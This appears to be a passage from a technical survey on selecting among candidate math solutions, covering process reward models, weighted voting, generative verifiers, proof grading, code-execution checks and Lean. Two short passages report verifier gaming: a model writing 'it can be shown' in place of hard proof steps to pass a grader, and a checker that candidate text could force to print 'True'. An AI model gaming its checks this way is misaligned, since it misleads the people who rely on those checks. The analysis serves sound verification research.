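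Because that value depends on every step, training can combine step labels with cheaper labels for the final outcome. Gan and colleagues trained a model on 20% of PRM800K and three outcome-labeled solutions for each step-labeled one. They tested it on MATH-500 with six generators and averaged best-of-N accuracy over pools of 8 to 128 candidates. Their method scored 74.4%, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM 74.1%, and an ordinary PRM trained on step labels 69.1%. With candidates from a distilled DeepSeek reasoning model, their method scored 63.3% and the ordinary PRM 46.0%, which is below the 51.6% for a single attempt.

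Repair contributed only part of this. Removing it lowered average accuracy from 74.4% to 73.6%. With outcome labels alone, accuracy was 74.2%, so step labels added almost nothing to selection. They mattered much more for finding errors, where removing them lowered the ProcessBench score from 65.8 to 56.2.

PRMs can also guide a search while the solutions are still incomplete. In the experiments of Gan and colleagues, the system kept the four best partial solutions, generated several continuations of each, and repeated the process. Removing repair lowered performance in this search by 3.3 points. A chance-of-recovery label suits search better than it suits error detection, because search depends on identifying which partial solutions are likely to lead to a correct answer.

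### Weights that depend on the PRM and the generator

A system can combine PRM scores with vote counts, since the two carry different information. Han and colleagues propose two fixed rules, both of which use a candidate's minimum step score as its score. The first rule returns the most common answer if at least half the candidates share it, and otherwise returns the answer of the highest-scoring candidate. On the counting problem it returns 8, which has exactly four of the eight votes. The second rule rescales the answers' frequencies and mean scores to run from 0 to 1, then returns the answer with the highest average of the two. If every candidate has the step scores given earlier for its answer, this rule returns 12, which gets 0.83, while 8 gets 0.50 and 16 gets 0.10.

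Kuang and colleagues derive the best weights from probabilities. Suppose the generator gives the correct answer to a problem with probability q and spreads the rest evenly over m − 1 wrong answers. Assume also that, given the true answer, the candidates and their scores are independent. If answer A is true, each candidate with that answer contributes a factor of q × P(s | correct), where s is its PRM score. Every other candidate contributes (1 − q)/(m − 1) × P(s | wrong). Dividing by the product in which all candidates are wrong, which is the same for every A, leaves only the candidates that gave A. Taking logarithms turns their factors into a sum, so the best rule is a weighted vote in which each candidate has the weight

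w = ln[P(s | correct) / P(s | wrong)] + ln[q(m − 1) / (1 − q)].

The first term depends on how well the PRM separates this generator's correct solutions from its wrong ones, and the second on how reliable the generator is on the problem. On the counting problem, q = 3/8 and m = 3 make the second term 0.18. Suppose the scores of the solutions ending in 12 are twice as likely for correct solutions as for wrong ones, and the scores of those ending in 8 are half as likely. Each solution ending in 12 then has a weight of about 0.88, and each one ending in 8 has a weight of about −0.51. Because that weight is negative, adding more solutions ending in 8 with similar scores would make 8 less likely to win.

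A real system knows neither q nor the two score distributions. Kuang and colleagues therefore tested simpler weights, such as s − b or logit(s) − logit(b), where logit(s) = ln[s/(1 − s)]. They chose the threshold b on problems with known answers, separately for each pair of generator and PRM. The best b was consistently above zero, so low-scoring candidates received negative weights. These are accuracies on MATH with 32 candidates, averaged over five generators:

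| PRM | Majority vote | Best-of-32 | Vote weighted by raw scores | Vote with logit weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained on PRM800K | 57.1% | 52.7% | 57.4% | 57.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B, Mistral data | 57.1% | 58.3% | 59.4% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 57.1% | 61.8% | 60.8% | 63.3% |

The logit weights helped some pairs of generator and PRM much more than others. With the Llama-based PRM, they gained 5.9 points over raw scores for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek generator but only 1.7 for Mistral-7B. Averaged over all 35 pairs of five generators and seven PRMs, voting with logit weights overtook voting with raw scores while using about 37% of the computation on MATH and 21% on MATH-500.

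No single threshold suits every problem. When Kuang and colleagues used the answer key to fit the weights to each question, the Llama-based PRM reached 65.3%. Without the key, their estimates of q were off by more than 0.2 on average for most PRMs, and the method that used these estimates usually did worse than the simple thresholds.

When every candidate scores poorly, negative weights can also lower an answer's total each time it appears. With weights of s − 0.5, four candidates that share an answer and score 0.30 each total −0.8, while a single candidate at 0.40 totals −0.1, so the vote returns the answer that appeared only once. The assumption that wrong answers are equally likely is also doubtful. It fails on the counting problem, where 8 is far more common than 16.

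## Language models that write critiques and grade proofs

A generative verifier reads the problem and one candidate solution, writes an analysis, and ends with a verdict. The analysis can explain what is wrong with a step, while a low score from a process reward model can only show which step is suspect. For a candidate that answers 8 on the counting problem, the analysis might show that x = 0, y = 5 works but is missing from the candidate's list.

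Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, introduced the method and turned the verdict into a number. After the analysis comes the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and the score is the probability the model gives to the token "Yes". Sampled analyses of the same solution differ, so the verifier can write K of them and average:

score = (1/K) × Σᵢ P(Yes | problem, solution, analysis i).

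They usually set K to 32. An ordinary outcome reward model is a classifier that scores a solution in one pass, with no space to redo a calculation. In one of their examples, a woman spends 4 hours writing a song, 2 hours recording it and 90 minutes editing it, and the solution divides 90 by 7.5 to find the share of time spent editing. The classifier scored this solution 0.84. The generative verifier scored it 0.25, and one of its analyses included the missing conversion of 90 minutes to 1.5 hours.

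To train the verifier, the team had Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro write analyses of GSM8K solutions and kept those whose verdict matched the solution's known label. A random verdict would match half the time, so this filter alone would let through many bad analyses. They therefore showed Gemini a reference solution while it wrote, but left the reference out of the verifier's training.

A verifier built on Gemma2-9B, a small open model, raised accuracy on GSM8K from 73% for a single solution to 93.4% for best-of-N. On MATH, which it had not been trained on, it matched the classifier's best-of-32 accuracy with 6.4 times fewer candidates, though it wrote up to 32 analyses of each candidate. A version that answered "Yes" or "No" with no analysis did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, so most of the improvement came from writing the analyses. Gemini 1.0 Pro, used as a judge without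 being trained for it, did worse than the much smaller trained verifiers, so training mattered too.

A system can also combine the analyses in other ways. Suppose a verifier takes a typical candidate solution for each answer to the counting problem and writes three analyses of it.

| Answer | Probability of "Yes" | Mean | Majority verdict | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.02 | 0.59 | accept | 0.02 |
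| 12 | 0.95, 0.90, 0.40 | 0.75 | accept | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.10, 0.05, 0.15 | 0.10 | reject | 0.05 |

Only the third analysis of the first candidate tested x = 0 and found the error. A majority vote ignores that finding, the mean gives it partial weight, and the minimum bases the score on it alone. Because the minimum also lets one mistaken objection sink a correct solution, it suits systems with enough candidates that losing a few good ones is acceptable.

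### Problems that ask for a proof

Majority vote can't choose among proofs, and an answer key can't label them for training an outcome reward model, but a written critique can still help judge them. If a proof that the counting problem has exactly 12 solutions never considers x = 0, a critique that points out the omission gives a reason to reject the proof, and a model can use it to repair the proof.

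Many recent proof systems generate proofs, criticize them and revise them in a loop. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) starts with 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, ranks the proofs by average score, and revises the best ones for up to 16 rounds or until a proof passes all 64 analyses. If the analyses are independent, each must accept a sound proof with probability 0.989 for the proof to pass all 64 half the time. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same procedure with 128 initial proofs, so it runs 8,192 analyses before any revision. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (2026) describes a related system, Aletheia, that applies the loop to research-level mathematics.

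### MaxProof from the first candidates to the final choice

*MaxProof* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax, writes, verifies and revises proofs and compares them in pairs, with a different prompt for each task.

M3 writes 32 proofs, then verifies each one four times. Each time, it assesses the steps, lists the errors and gives one of four verdicts, from "no errors" to "fundamentally wrong". The proof's score is the lowest of the four results, and the system keeps the critique that produced it. M3 also writes a short summary of each proof's approach and main problem.

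In each round of revision, the system picks four high-scoring proofs, skipping any that already have a perfect score and any that share a long opening with another pick. M3 revises each in two ways. A "patch" repairs the listed errors and keeps the rest, so it would add the missing case to a proof that omitted the zeros. A "rewrite" tries another route, such as checking for every x from −5 to 5 whether 25 − x² is a square. Both prompts include summaries of the other proofs, so M3 can borrow their ideas or avoid their mistakes. The system verifies the eight new proofs and adds them to the pool.

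The loop ends after ten rounds, or earlier if two proofs have perfect scores. The four highest-scoring proofs then enter a knockout tournament. In each match, M3 judges three times which proof is more correct, and the majority verdict decides the winner. One problem takes at most 112 proofs, 448 verifications and nine comparisons, plus the summaries.

Chen and colleagues tested the system on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) and the 2026 United States of America Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Each contest has six problems worth seven points apiece. The two middle columns below show the sum of the pool's best scores on each problem.

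| Contest | M3, one attempt | Best of the first 32 proofs | Best after revision | Returned by MaxProof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | 27 | 24 | 35 | 35 |
| USAMO 2026 | 26 | 36 | 40 | 36 |

Both final scores reach the threshold for a human gold medal, but the gains have different sources. On the IMO, revision added 11 points to the best initial proofs. Those proofs scored less in total than M3's single attempt, which presumably came from a separate run. On the USAMO, the first 32 proofs already included enough good ones for 36 points, although according to a note in the appendix, one of the perfect proofs appeared only in the fourth round. Chen and colleagues write that sampling 32 proofs should add far less than ten points, but their table suggests that it could have added all ten with a perfect selector.

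It is less clear who graded the proofs. Chen and colleagues report that unnamed experts reviewed the returned proofs, agreed with the scores, and found every seven-point proof complete and correct. Two pages on the benchmark-tracking site LLM Stats, *IMO 2025* and *USAMO 2026*, describe a procedure in which two strong models grade each proof against a human rubric and the lower grade counts. If MiniMax obtained the scores this way, the expert review is the only human check on them. By contrast, Google DeepMind (2025) quotes the IMO's president confirming that its Gemini Deep Think scored 35 on the same IMO problems.

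The published template for M3's verification prompt also has a field for a reference solution. A system facing a new problem would have to leave this field empty, so results from a run with it filled in would overstate what the method can do.

### How well models agree with human graders

In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested language models on fluent proofs with gaps. They planted errors, such as using a lemma without justifying it, in correct solutions to the six USAMO 2025 problems. Two experts graded the resulting 48 flawed or partly flawed proofs on a scale from 0 to 7.

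They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average squared difference between two graders' scores to the average expected if their scores were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. The two experts' kappa was 0.76. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within a point 85% of the time.

The table shows four models that had both a reference solution and the marking scheme. Bias is the average number of points by which the model's grade exceeded the experts'.

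| Grader | Kappa, one attempt | Kappa, vote of 16 | Bias, vote of 16 | Kappa, MABGrader | Bias, MABGrader |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.59 | 0.64 | −0.62 | 0.66 | −0.60 |
| Gemini-3-Pro-Preview | 0.45 | 0.45 | +1.38 | 0.63 | +0.34 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.33 | 0.30 | +1.81 | 0.57 | −0.98 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.28 | +2.15 | 0.35 | +0.20 |

Three of the four models graded too generously, by 1.4 to 2.2 points out of 7, and voting over 16 attempts barely changed this. MABGrader, the team's own method, has the model write a defense of every possible grade from 0 to 7 and then rate how fair each one is. It gives more ratings to the grades that look best or that it has rated least. The method removed most of the excess generosity in Gemini and Kimi but made Qwen too strict.

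Selectors usually lack the reference solution and marking scheme that these graders had, as when they choose among proofs of a new problem. Without them, no model that Ospanov and colleagues tested had a kappa above 0.53, and MABGrader can't run.

*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compares an automatic grader, ProofAutoGrader, with human experts on 840 proofs by 14 models. It reports that the grader's average grade for each model correlates with the experts' average at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. Averaging can hide errors on single proofs, because a grade that is too generous can cancel one that is too strict. A grader that added a point to every grade could also still have a correlation of 1. When Ospanov and colleagues used the ProofAutoGrader prompt with their four models, kappa for single proofs was between 0.19 and 0.52. Automatic grading can therefore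 be good enough to rank models but still be a poor way to choose one proof. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* advises keeping human checks on individual grades, and its grader most often confused incorrect proofs with partly correct ones.

*RefGrader* (2025) also found that a single grading attempt predicted human scores poorly on proofs from the MathArena benchmark and the IMO Shortlist. Its baseline for MathArena, a grader that gives every proof the average score, would be off by an average of about 1.9 points.

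The human judges for *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025) marked each proof correct or incorrect. After several hundred proofs, they began to see a summary written by OpenAI's o4-mini, without a verdict. Their agreement with o4-mini's verdicts did not change significantly, which suggests that the summaries had not swayed them. The team still withheld the summaries from the human judges in tests where a model judge selected the proof.

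MiniMax found that an earlier model, while training against a single grader, tended to write phrases such as "it can be shown" in place of the hard part of a proof. The grader rarely flagged these gaps because the surrounding text was correct and contained the rubric's keywords.

A critique can also reject a bad proof for a false reason. Chen and colleagues reprint an answer to a 2010 IMO problem about moving coins among six boxes, to which the earlier grader had given full marks. A second judge, apparently another language model, scored it 0.05 out of 1 and rightly objected that the proof asserts its main claim without proving it. But this judge also claimed that the proof's answer, "yes", is wrong because a certain weighted sum of the coins never changes modulo 2011. The first possible move, taking one coin from box 1, where coins have weight 1, and adding two to box 2, where they have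 weight 2, raises the sum from 63 to 66. The correct answer is yes, so a model that revised the proof to satisfy this critique would have tried to prove something false.

### Asking for more verdicts

One might expect a majority of several verdicts to be safer than one. Iyengar shows when it is not. Suppose that each candidate has its own probability q of passing a single check, and that repeated checks of it are otherwise independent. A majority of three then accepts it with probability

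3q² − 2q³,

which is larger than q if q is above one half and smaller if q is below. With more checks, the probability moves toward 1 or 0. Voting therefore helps against a wrong candidate that most checks reject, and makes matters worse with one that most checks accept.

Let T_k and F_k be the probabilities that a majority of k checks accepts a correct and a wrong candidate. If a share p of the candidates is correct, the precision ceiling is pT_k / (pT_k + (1 − p)F_k). Going from one check to k lowers it exactly when

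F_k / F₁ > T_k / T₁,

that is, when voting multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones.

On the counting problem, the share of candidates that are correct, p, is 3/8. Suppose one check accepts each correct candidate with probability 0.9 and each wrong one with probability 0.7, because the incomplete lists look complete. Taking the majority of three independent checks raises these probabilities to 0.972 and 0.784. Correct acceptances grow by a factor of 1.08 and wrong ones by 1.12, so the ceiling, which is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, falls from 0.436 to 0.427. As more checks are added, it falls toward 0.375, the same as picking a candidate at random. If one check accepted wrong candidates with probability 0.3 instead, a majority of three would raise the ceiling from 0.643 to 0.730.

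Iyengar measured this with eight language-model judges, sending each check to one of them at random:

| | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| Change in true acceptances, nine checks instead of one | × 1.026 | × 1.07 |
| Change in false acceptances | × 1.052 | × 0.75 |
| Problems on which the ceiling fell | 61% | – |
| Problems on which the ceiling rose | – | 86% |
| Change in accuracy, 4 to 64 candidates | −0.3 to +0.1 points | +1.2 to +4.8 points |

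The condition held on MATH-500 overall but not on GPQA. The damage on MATH-500 was negligible, since the average ceiling stayed at about 0.72, but the eight extra checks per candidate brought no improvement because the judges' errors overlapped. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers passed at least six of the eight checks.

If all four checks must accept a candidate, the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.7 from the counting problem mean that 66% of correct candidates and 24% of wrong ones pass, which raises the ceiling to 0.62. This supports MaxProof's use of the minimum rather than a majority. But no rule for combining verdicts will catch a wrong proof that passes every check (q = 1).

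### Comparing proofs in pairs

Several proofs can have the same score, and a difference between a 6 and a 7 may be noise. In a pairwise comparison, the judge reads two proofs together and picks the better one, so it doesn't have to score them consistently on an absolute scale. *MaxProof*, MiniMax's own account of the system, gives this as the reason for using a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

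Suppose the judge picks the better proof 70% of the time, independently on each vote. A majority of three votes is then right 78% of the time, so the best of four proofs, which has to win two matches, wins the tournament 61% of the time. Votes by the same model on the same pair are unlikely to be independent, so the real figure could be lower.

On the second problem of the USAMO 2026, a rewrite in the eighth round produced a proof worth 6 points, but in the tournament M3 chose one worth 2 because of its style. This choice lost four points, the whole difference between 40 and 36. Chen and colleagues attribute such errors to proofs with nearly equal scores, but 6 and 2 aren't nearly equal, unless M3's scores during the search differed from those in the table. The argument for pairwise comparison supports using it only when scores are close, but MaxProof runs the tournament every time.

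A tournament also always picks a winner, even when every proof in the pool is worth 0 points, as happened on the last problem of the IMO 2025. A system that should sometimes decline to answer therefore still needs an absolute score for each proof.

### When the same model writes and judges

MaxProof uses one model, M3, to write, verify and compare proofs, and DeepSeekMath-V2 also uses one model to write and verify them. Zhang and colleagues found that also training a verifier to write correct solutions made it better at verifying, but too much of this training made it worse.

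A judge may miss an error in a proof for the same reason the error was made. A model that tends to leave out the zeros when it lists the pairs may miss them again when it checks the list. MaxProof's rule of waiting for two perfect proofs offers limited protection. If 5% of perfect scores were wrong, and the errors were independent, both proofs would be wrong only 0.25% of the time. But if the same weakness caused all the errors on a problem, the second proof would add no safety. The expert review found no errors in the nine returned proofs that had full marks, which is encouraging, but nine successes are still compatible with an error rate of up to 28% at 95% confidence.

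Using a different model as the judge should help, but Iyengar's results with eight judges show that separate models can accept the same wrong answers. Researchers who evaluate models face a related problem. Ospanov and colleagues used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to generate a second, synthetic set of flawed proofs, and then didn't test that model because earlier work had found that models are biased when they validate their own output. When Chen and colleagues compared M3 with other models on a benchmark of 60 proof problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 graded the proofs and GPT-5.5, also from OpenAI, came first. The ranking may well be right, but a grader from another developer would make it more convincing.

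A verifier that can solve the problem itself may fill in a step missing from the proof and fail to flag the gap. MiniMax therefore instructs its verifier to separate what the proof states from what the verifier has inferred, and reports that this instruction produced some of the system's largest gains.

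## Checking answers by running code

A language model that checks a calculation can make the same mistake as the model that wrote it. A Python interpreter adds and multiplies whole numbers without error, so many systems have a model write a short program and use its output to help choose an answer. The program can compute the answer from scratch, test a proposed answer, or check individual calculations in a solution.

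When programs compute the answers, the system can take a majority vote over their outputs. *AMTFV* (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier systems of this general kind: PAL, which translates a problem into Python, and ToRA, which mixes reasoning in words with calls to tools. In Nitarach's competition system, each of the eight attempts could run Python before the vote. Running code removes arithmetic slips, but the program still computes whatever the model thought the problem asked for. On the counting problem, a program that counts only positive integers returns 2, and one that multiplies this count by four, for the possible signs, returns 8. If most of the programs use the second method, the vote returns 8, as it did without code.

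A program can test an answer by substituting it back into the problem or by searching every possibility. Substitution works well if the problem asks for one solution of an equation. If the problem asks how many solutions there are, substitution can confirm each pair on a candidate's list but can't find a missing one. An exhaustive search would find any missing pairs, and here it has to try only 121.

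Suppose the candidates list their pairs, and the one that answers 16 lists each pair containing a zero twice. The checks then give these verdicts:

| Check | Answer 8 | Answer 12 | Answer 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single calculations, such as 9 + 16 = 25 and 8 + 8 = 16 | accept | accept | accept |
| Substitute every listed pair | accept | accept | accept |
| Substitute every listed pair and count the different ones | accept | accept | reject |
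| Search from −5 to 5, which returns 12 | reject | accept | reject |
| Search from −5 to 4, which returns 10 | reject | reject | reject |
| Search from −4 to 4, which returns 8 | accept | reject | reject |

The search from −5 to 4 is an easy mistake to make, because Python's `range(-5, 5)` excludes 5. It misses (5, 0) and (0, 5) and rejects every candidate. Drawing more candidates doesn't help, since the same faulty program rejects each new correct one. But the system can detect that nothing passed and have the model write another check. The search from −4 to 4 does more harm, because it accepts the four wrong candidates with no sign of an error.

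An exhaustive search is another attempt at the problem. If it is right, the system could return its output and ignore the candidates. Comparing its output with a candidate's answer is useful because a program and a written solution may fail in different ways, but a disagreement doesn't show which is wrong. A model that reads a candidate before writing the program may copy the candidate's assumptions.

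### A program as a first filter

In *T1*, Kang, Jeong and Cho (2025) used programs to help very small models check their own solutions. In a preliminary test, a Llama model with 1 billion parameters judged whether sums of three to ten three-digit numbers were correct, when half of the answers were slightly wrong. Its accuracy fell sharply as the sums grew longer. Having the model write code for each sum removed most of this decline.

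Their full method gives each candidate the score

f × r,

where f is 1 if a program accepts the candidate and 0 if not, and r is the score from a PRM or a generative verifier. The scores then go into a weighted vote. The small model writes four programs per candidate, and f is 1 if any of them prints "True". This protects correct candidates from a badly written program but lets more wrong ones through. If each program independently rejected 30% of correct candidates and accepted 10% of wrong ones, the four together would accept 99% of the correct candidates and 34% of the wrong ones.

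These are the accuracies, in percent, with 64 candidates from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The verifiers are the same size as the generator, and Kang and colleagues trained them on larger models' outputs.

| Selector | MATH-500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 45.8 | 69.5 |
| Generative verifier | 45.4 | 71.9 |
| Generative verifier with program filter | 50.6 | 74.6 |
| PRM | 47.4 | – |
| PRM with program filter | 53.2 | – |
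| Program filter alone | 52.4 | 73.6 |

The filter accounted for most of the gain. On MATH-500, it scored higher alone than with the generative verifier, and adding the PRM raised its score by less than a point. A second round of checking in words, without code, brought the generative verifier only to 46.0%, so checking twice doesn't explain the gain by itself.

Kang and colleagues also tested the generative verifier on single MATH-500 solutions. Adding the filter raised the share of accepted solutions that were correct from 62% to 77%, but lowered the true acceptance rate (the share of correct solutions accepted) from 78% to 74%. Together with the overall accuracy of the verdicts, these figures imply that the false acceptance rate (the share of incorrect solutions accepted) fell from about 18% to about 8%, which makes the tradeoff worthwhile when there are 64 candidates.

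The filter helped most in algebra, number theory, and counting and probability. Accuracy fell in geometry and on the hardest of MATH's five difficulty levels. A program can recompute a sum more easily than it can check a solution's interpretation of a diagram.

The filter worked well in one of their examples. A candidate solution to (3x − 9)/2 = x + 37 contained 374 in place of 2 × 37 and ended with x = 383. The generative verifier approved every step, but the program solved the equation with SymPy, a Python library for algebra, and rejected the answer.

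In another example, a program rejected a correct answer of 3√3/4. Kang and colleagues explain that equal expressions can differ in form, but their printed code suggests a more specific cause. It divides 27 by 16 with ordinary Python division, which gives the decimal 1.6875, before taking the square root with SymPy. The result is a rounded decimal, which Python treats as unequal to the exact expression.

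How much computation the programs add depends on the verifier. On average, a solution took 574 tokens, the generative verifier's analyses of it took 4,431, and the programs took 611, so the programs add little compared with the analyses. A process reward model (PRM) generates no text, so adding programs to it roughly doubles the total computation. For the same total computation, the PRM did better without programs at small budgets and worse without them at large ones.

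### Separating the check from the code

A model that writes a checking program has to decide what to test and get the loops and number types right. In AMTFV, Zou and colleagues give these jobs to separate agents. One agent describes a mathematical object and the result it needs, such as the set of integer pairs with x² + y² = 25 and its size. Another turns the request into a call to SymPy, an exact-fraction library or a similar tool. The first agent then continues its check using the result and accepts or rejects the answer.

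After a rejection, another agent tries to correct the answer. If it decides to keep the answer, the system revises the check instead. This would help with the search that returned 10, because if the agent kept 12, the system could look for the mistake in the program. The process runs for at most three rounds. It works on a single candidate, so its results measure how well it corrects an answer rather than how well it chooses among several.

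The test used 170 competition problems and seven model settings. ProgCo, an earlier method, has a model write a program to check the answer. ProgCo-Py adds feedback from running Python.

| Method | Average gain over the first answer | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProgCo | 3.4 points | 9.4% | 3.7% |
| ProgCo-Py | 4.7 points | 12.2% | 4.2% |
| AMTFV | 8.8 points | 18.4% | 2.8% |

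Of the comparisons here, ProgCo versus ProgCo-Py comes closest to testing execution alone, and the difference is only 1.3 points. AMTFV gained another 4.0 points (95% interval 2.1 to 6.0), but it also changed how the agents plan and revise their checks, so exact computation may not account for the whole gain.

The gain varied widely between models. DeepSeek-V4-Flash rose from 44.1% to 61.2% without extended reasoning, but only from 88.8% to 89.4% with it, a gain of one problem out of 170.

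With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, checking and correcting took about 200,000 tokens and 21 model calls per problem, compared with more than a million tokens for ProgCo-Py. A system could instead use those 200,000 tokens to sample many more solutions and vote among them. The only voting method in the main comparison used three reasoning paths, so the comparison doesn't show which use of the tokens is better.

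The choice of arithmetic matters for one problem in the set, which asks for the sum of the fractional parts of aⁿ/97, with a and n each running from 1 to 96, rounded to the nearest integer. The first answer, 4608, was based on the assumption that for every n the remainders of aⁿ after division by 97 are the numbers 1 to 96 in some order. This is false for many n, including n = 96, where every remainder is 1.

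AMTFV computed the sum exactly as 439,312/97, which rounds to 4529. ProgCo-Py tried to take the fractional part of aⁿ/97 directly and kept 4608 as its answer. The largest of these powers has 191 digits, while an ordinary floating-point number holds about 16, so the division would lose the fractional part entirely.

### Problems that ask for a construction

Code execution is best suited to problems that ask for an object, such as a coloring, a graph or a counterexample. The candidate solution supplies the object, so the program only has to test its properties. Two valid objects can also look different, which would split a majority vote, but a good checker accepts both.

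*ComBench* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds 50 tasks of this kind from olympiad combinatorics problems. One comes from the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad. A mountain has n² stations at different heights, and two companies each run k cable cars, each of which goes from one station to a higher one. Within a company, no two cars share a starting point or a finishing point, and a car that starts higher also finishes higher. The goal is to find the smallest k that guarantees that both companies connect the same two stations, directly or through a chain of their own cars, and the answer is n² − n + 1.

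The solution includes an example showing that one car fewer isn't enough. ComBench fixes n = 33, so there are 1,089 stations and each company has 1,056 cars. In the reference example, company A runs a car from each station to the next one up, except from the multiples of 33. Company B runs a car from station i to station i + 33 wherever that station exists. Company A therefore connects only stations in the same block of 33, and company B connects only stations in different blocks.

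The checking program counts the cars, tests the rules on starting and finishing points, follows every chain, and rejects the example if both companies' chains link the same pair of points. If the program accepts the example, 1,056 cars are not enough when n = 33. The solution still has to prove in words that 1,057 cars are always enough for n = 33, and it has to prove the result for other values of n.

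The checking program accepted 75% of the constructions from each of GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Kimi K2.6. On ComBench's 50 other problems, which need only a written solution, a language-model grader gave them average scores of 62%, 56% and 44%, so constructing an object and writing a proof appear to be different skills. On 68% of the construction problems, GPT-5.5 produced both a full-mark proof and a valid construction in at least one of four attempts, but it did so in all four on only 42%. A selector could help on the 26% where only some attempts succeeded, though the checking program would judge only the construction.

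### Does the program check the right thing?

A program that checks a construction can run without errors and still test a different claim from the one in the problem. For example, a checker for the cable-car problem that compared only direct rides would wrongly accept networks in which both companies connect the same pair of stations through different chains of rides.

Zhang and colleagues therefore audit each task before they accept it. With help from a language model, they compare the original problem, the reference answer, the instruction to the solver, the reference object and the code. They rewrite the task if it has become easier than the original problem or differs from it in some other way, and they rewrite the code if it omits a condition, tests the wrong property or fits only the reference object. They then run the code on the reference object, which the code must accept.

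That last test can only catch false rejections, so a program that printed "True" for everything would pass it. The human reviewers at the end check for false acceptances by asking whether the program rejects plausible but incomplete objects. They also ask whether it would accept valid objects other than the reference.

Another weakness of the published cable-car checker is that it runs the candidate's text as a Python expression and passes the construction if the program prints "True". Unless the surrounding system prevents it, that expression could print "True" itself and end the program before any test runs.

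Incomplete software tests can accept faulty programs. Stroebl and colleagues, whose programming experiments showed how false acceptances limit accuracy, also read ten programs that had passed the standard tests but failed a longer set. One was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list but also converted decimals to whole numbers. It passed because the standard tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs mishandled an empty list or ran too slowly on large inputs.

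When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was at most five for all four models in the main test. With small penalties, the best number was much higher for some model families than for others, and the researchers found no intuitive reason for this. In Iyengar's data, wrong programs from stronger models passed tests more often, so a set of tests that is adequate for one model may not be adequate for its successor.

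People wrote the tests in those benchmarks, but a model usually has to write the check for a new mathematics problem. In *AutoPyVerifier*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) had five models write small sets of Python checks meant to work for a whole benchmark, and measured how well these predicted whether GPT-4.1's answers to AIME problems were correct. They used F1, which combines precision with the true acceptance rate and is 100 for a perfect checker. The first versions scored between 38.8 and 56.6. Three of the five scored exactly 38.8, which would happen if their checks gave every answer the same verdict.

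A search then revised the checks over 20 steps, using examples of their mistakes, and the scores rose to between 51.5 and 80.1. These scores are probably too high, because the search chose the checks using the same labeled answers they were scored on. The revised checks also worked on answers from another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scoring from 53.3 to 91.6, but the problems were again from AIME. The method also needs answers already labeled right or wrong, which a system solving a single new problem doesn't have.

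### What execution cannot establish

The search from −5 to 5 settles the counting problem only because no solution lies outside that range. If x were 6 or more, x² alone would exceed 25. This argument is easy, but the program doesn't include it. For other equations, a similar search can give the wrong answer. The equation x² − 61y² = 1 has no solution in positive integers up to a million, so a program that stopped there might report that none exist, but the smallest solution is x = 1,766,319,049 and y = 226,153,980.

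A finite search can refute a claim about all integers by finding one counterexample, but it can't prove the claim. The formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every integer n from 0 to 39, so a candidate solution containing the claim that it always does would pass those forty tests. At n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41² and therefore not prime.

A check on floating-point numbers can also pass when the numbers are not equal. The prompt in T1 includes an instruction to compare decimals with Python's `math.isclose`, which allows for rounding. With its default settings, this function treats 10,000,000,000 and 10,000,000,001 as equal. Problems with large integer answers need exact arithmetic, or the check may accept an answer that is off by one.

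In many proofs, code can check only a few calculations, and these can all be correct even if the reasoning that connects them is wrong. Confirming the final statement with a program doesn't help choose among candidate proofs either, because they all end with that statement.

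## Selecting answers with Lean proofs

Lean accepts a proof that the counting problem has 12 solutions only if the proof shows that no solution lies outside the range from −5 to 5, which the search program did not show.

A theorem in Lean has a statement, which is the claim in formal notation, and a proof. For the counting problem it could start like this:

```
theorem count :
    {p : ℤ × ℤ | p.1 ^ 2 + p.2 ^ 2 = 25}.ncard = 12 := by
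  sorry
```

ℤ stands for the integers, `p.1` and `p.2` are the two numbers in a pair, and `ncard` is the number of elements in the set. The proof goes after `:= by`. `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof, and Lean accepts it with a warning.

When Lean accepts this text, it confirms only that every symbol has a definition and that the expressions fit together. It would also accept the false statement with 8 in place of 12. To establish the claim, someone must replace `sorry` with a real proof, and the Lean kernel, a small program, must check every step. A false statement can pass this check only through a rare kernel bug or a shortcut such as an added axiom. A proof for 12 could show that x and y both lie between −5 and 5 and then go through the 121 pairs, but no proof exists for 8 or 16.

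### From candidates to a proved answer

A selector based on Lean first collects the different final answers in the pool, here 8, 12 and 16. An autoformalizer, a model that translates ordinary mathematical language into formal statements, writes a Lean statement for each answer. The system drops any statement that is not well formed. A prover, a model that writes formal proofs, then tries to prove the rest, and the kernel checks each attempt. If the kernel accepts a proof for one of the answers, the system returns that answer. If it accepts none, the system uses another selector, usually majority vote.

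With the statement above, this procedure can return 12 even though 12 has only three of the eight votes. But if the prover fails to find the proof, the majority vote returns 8.

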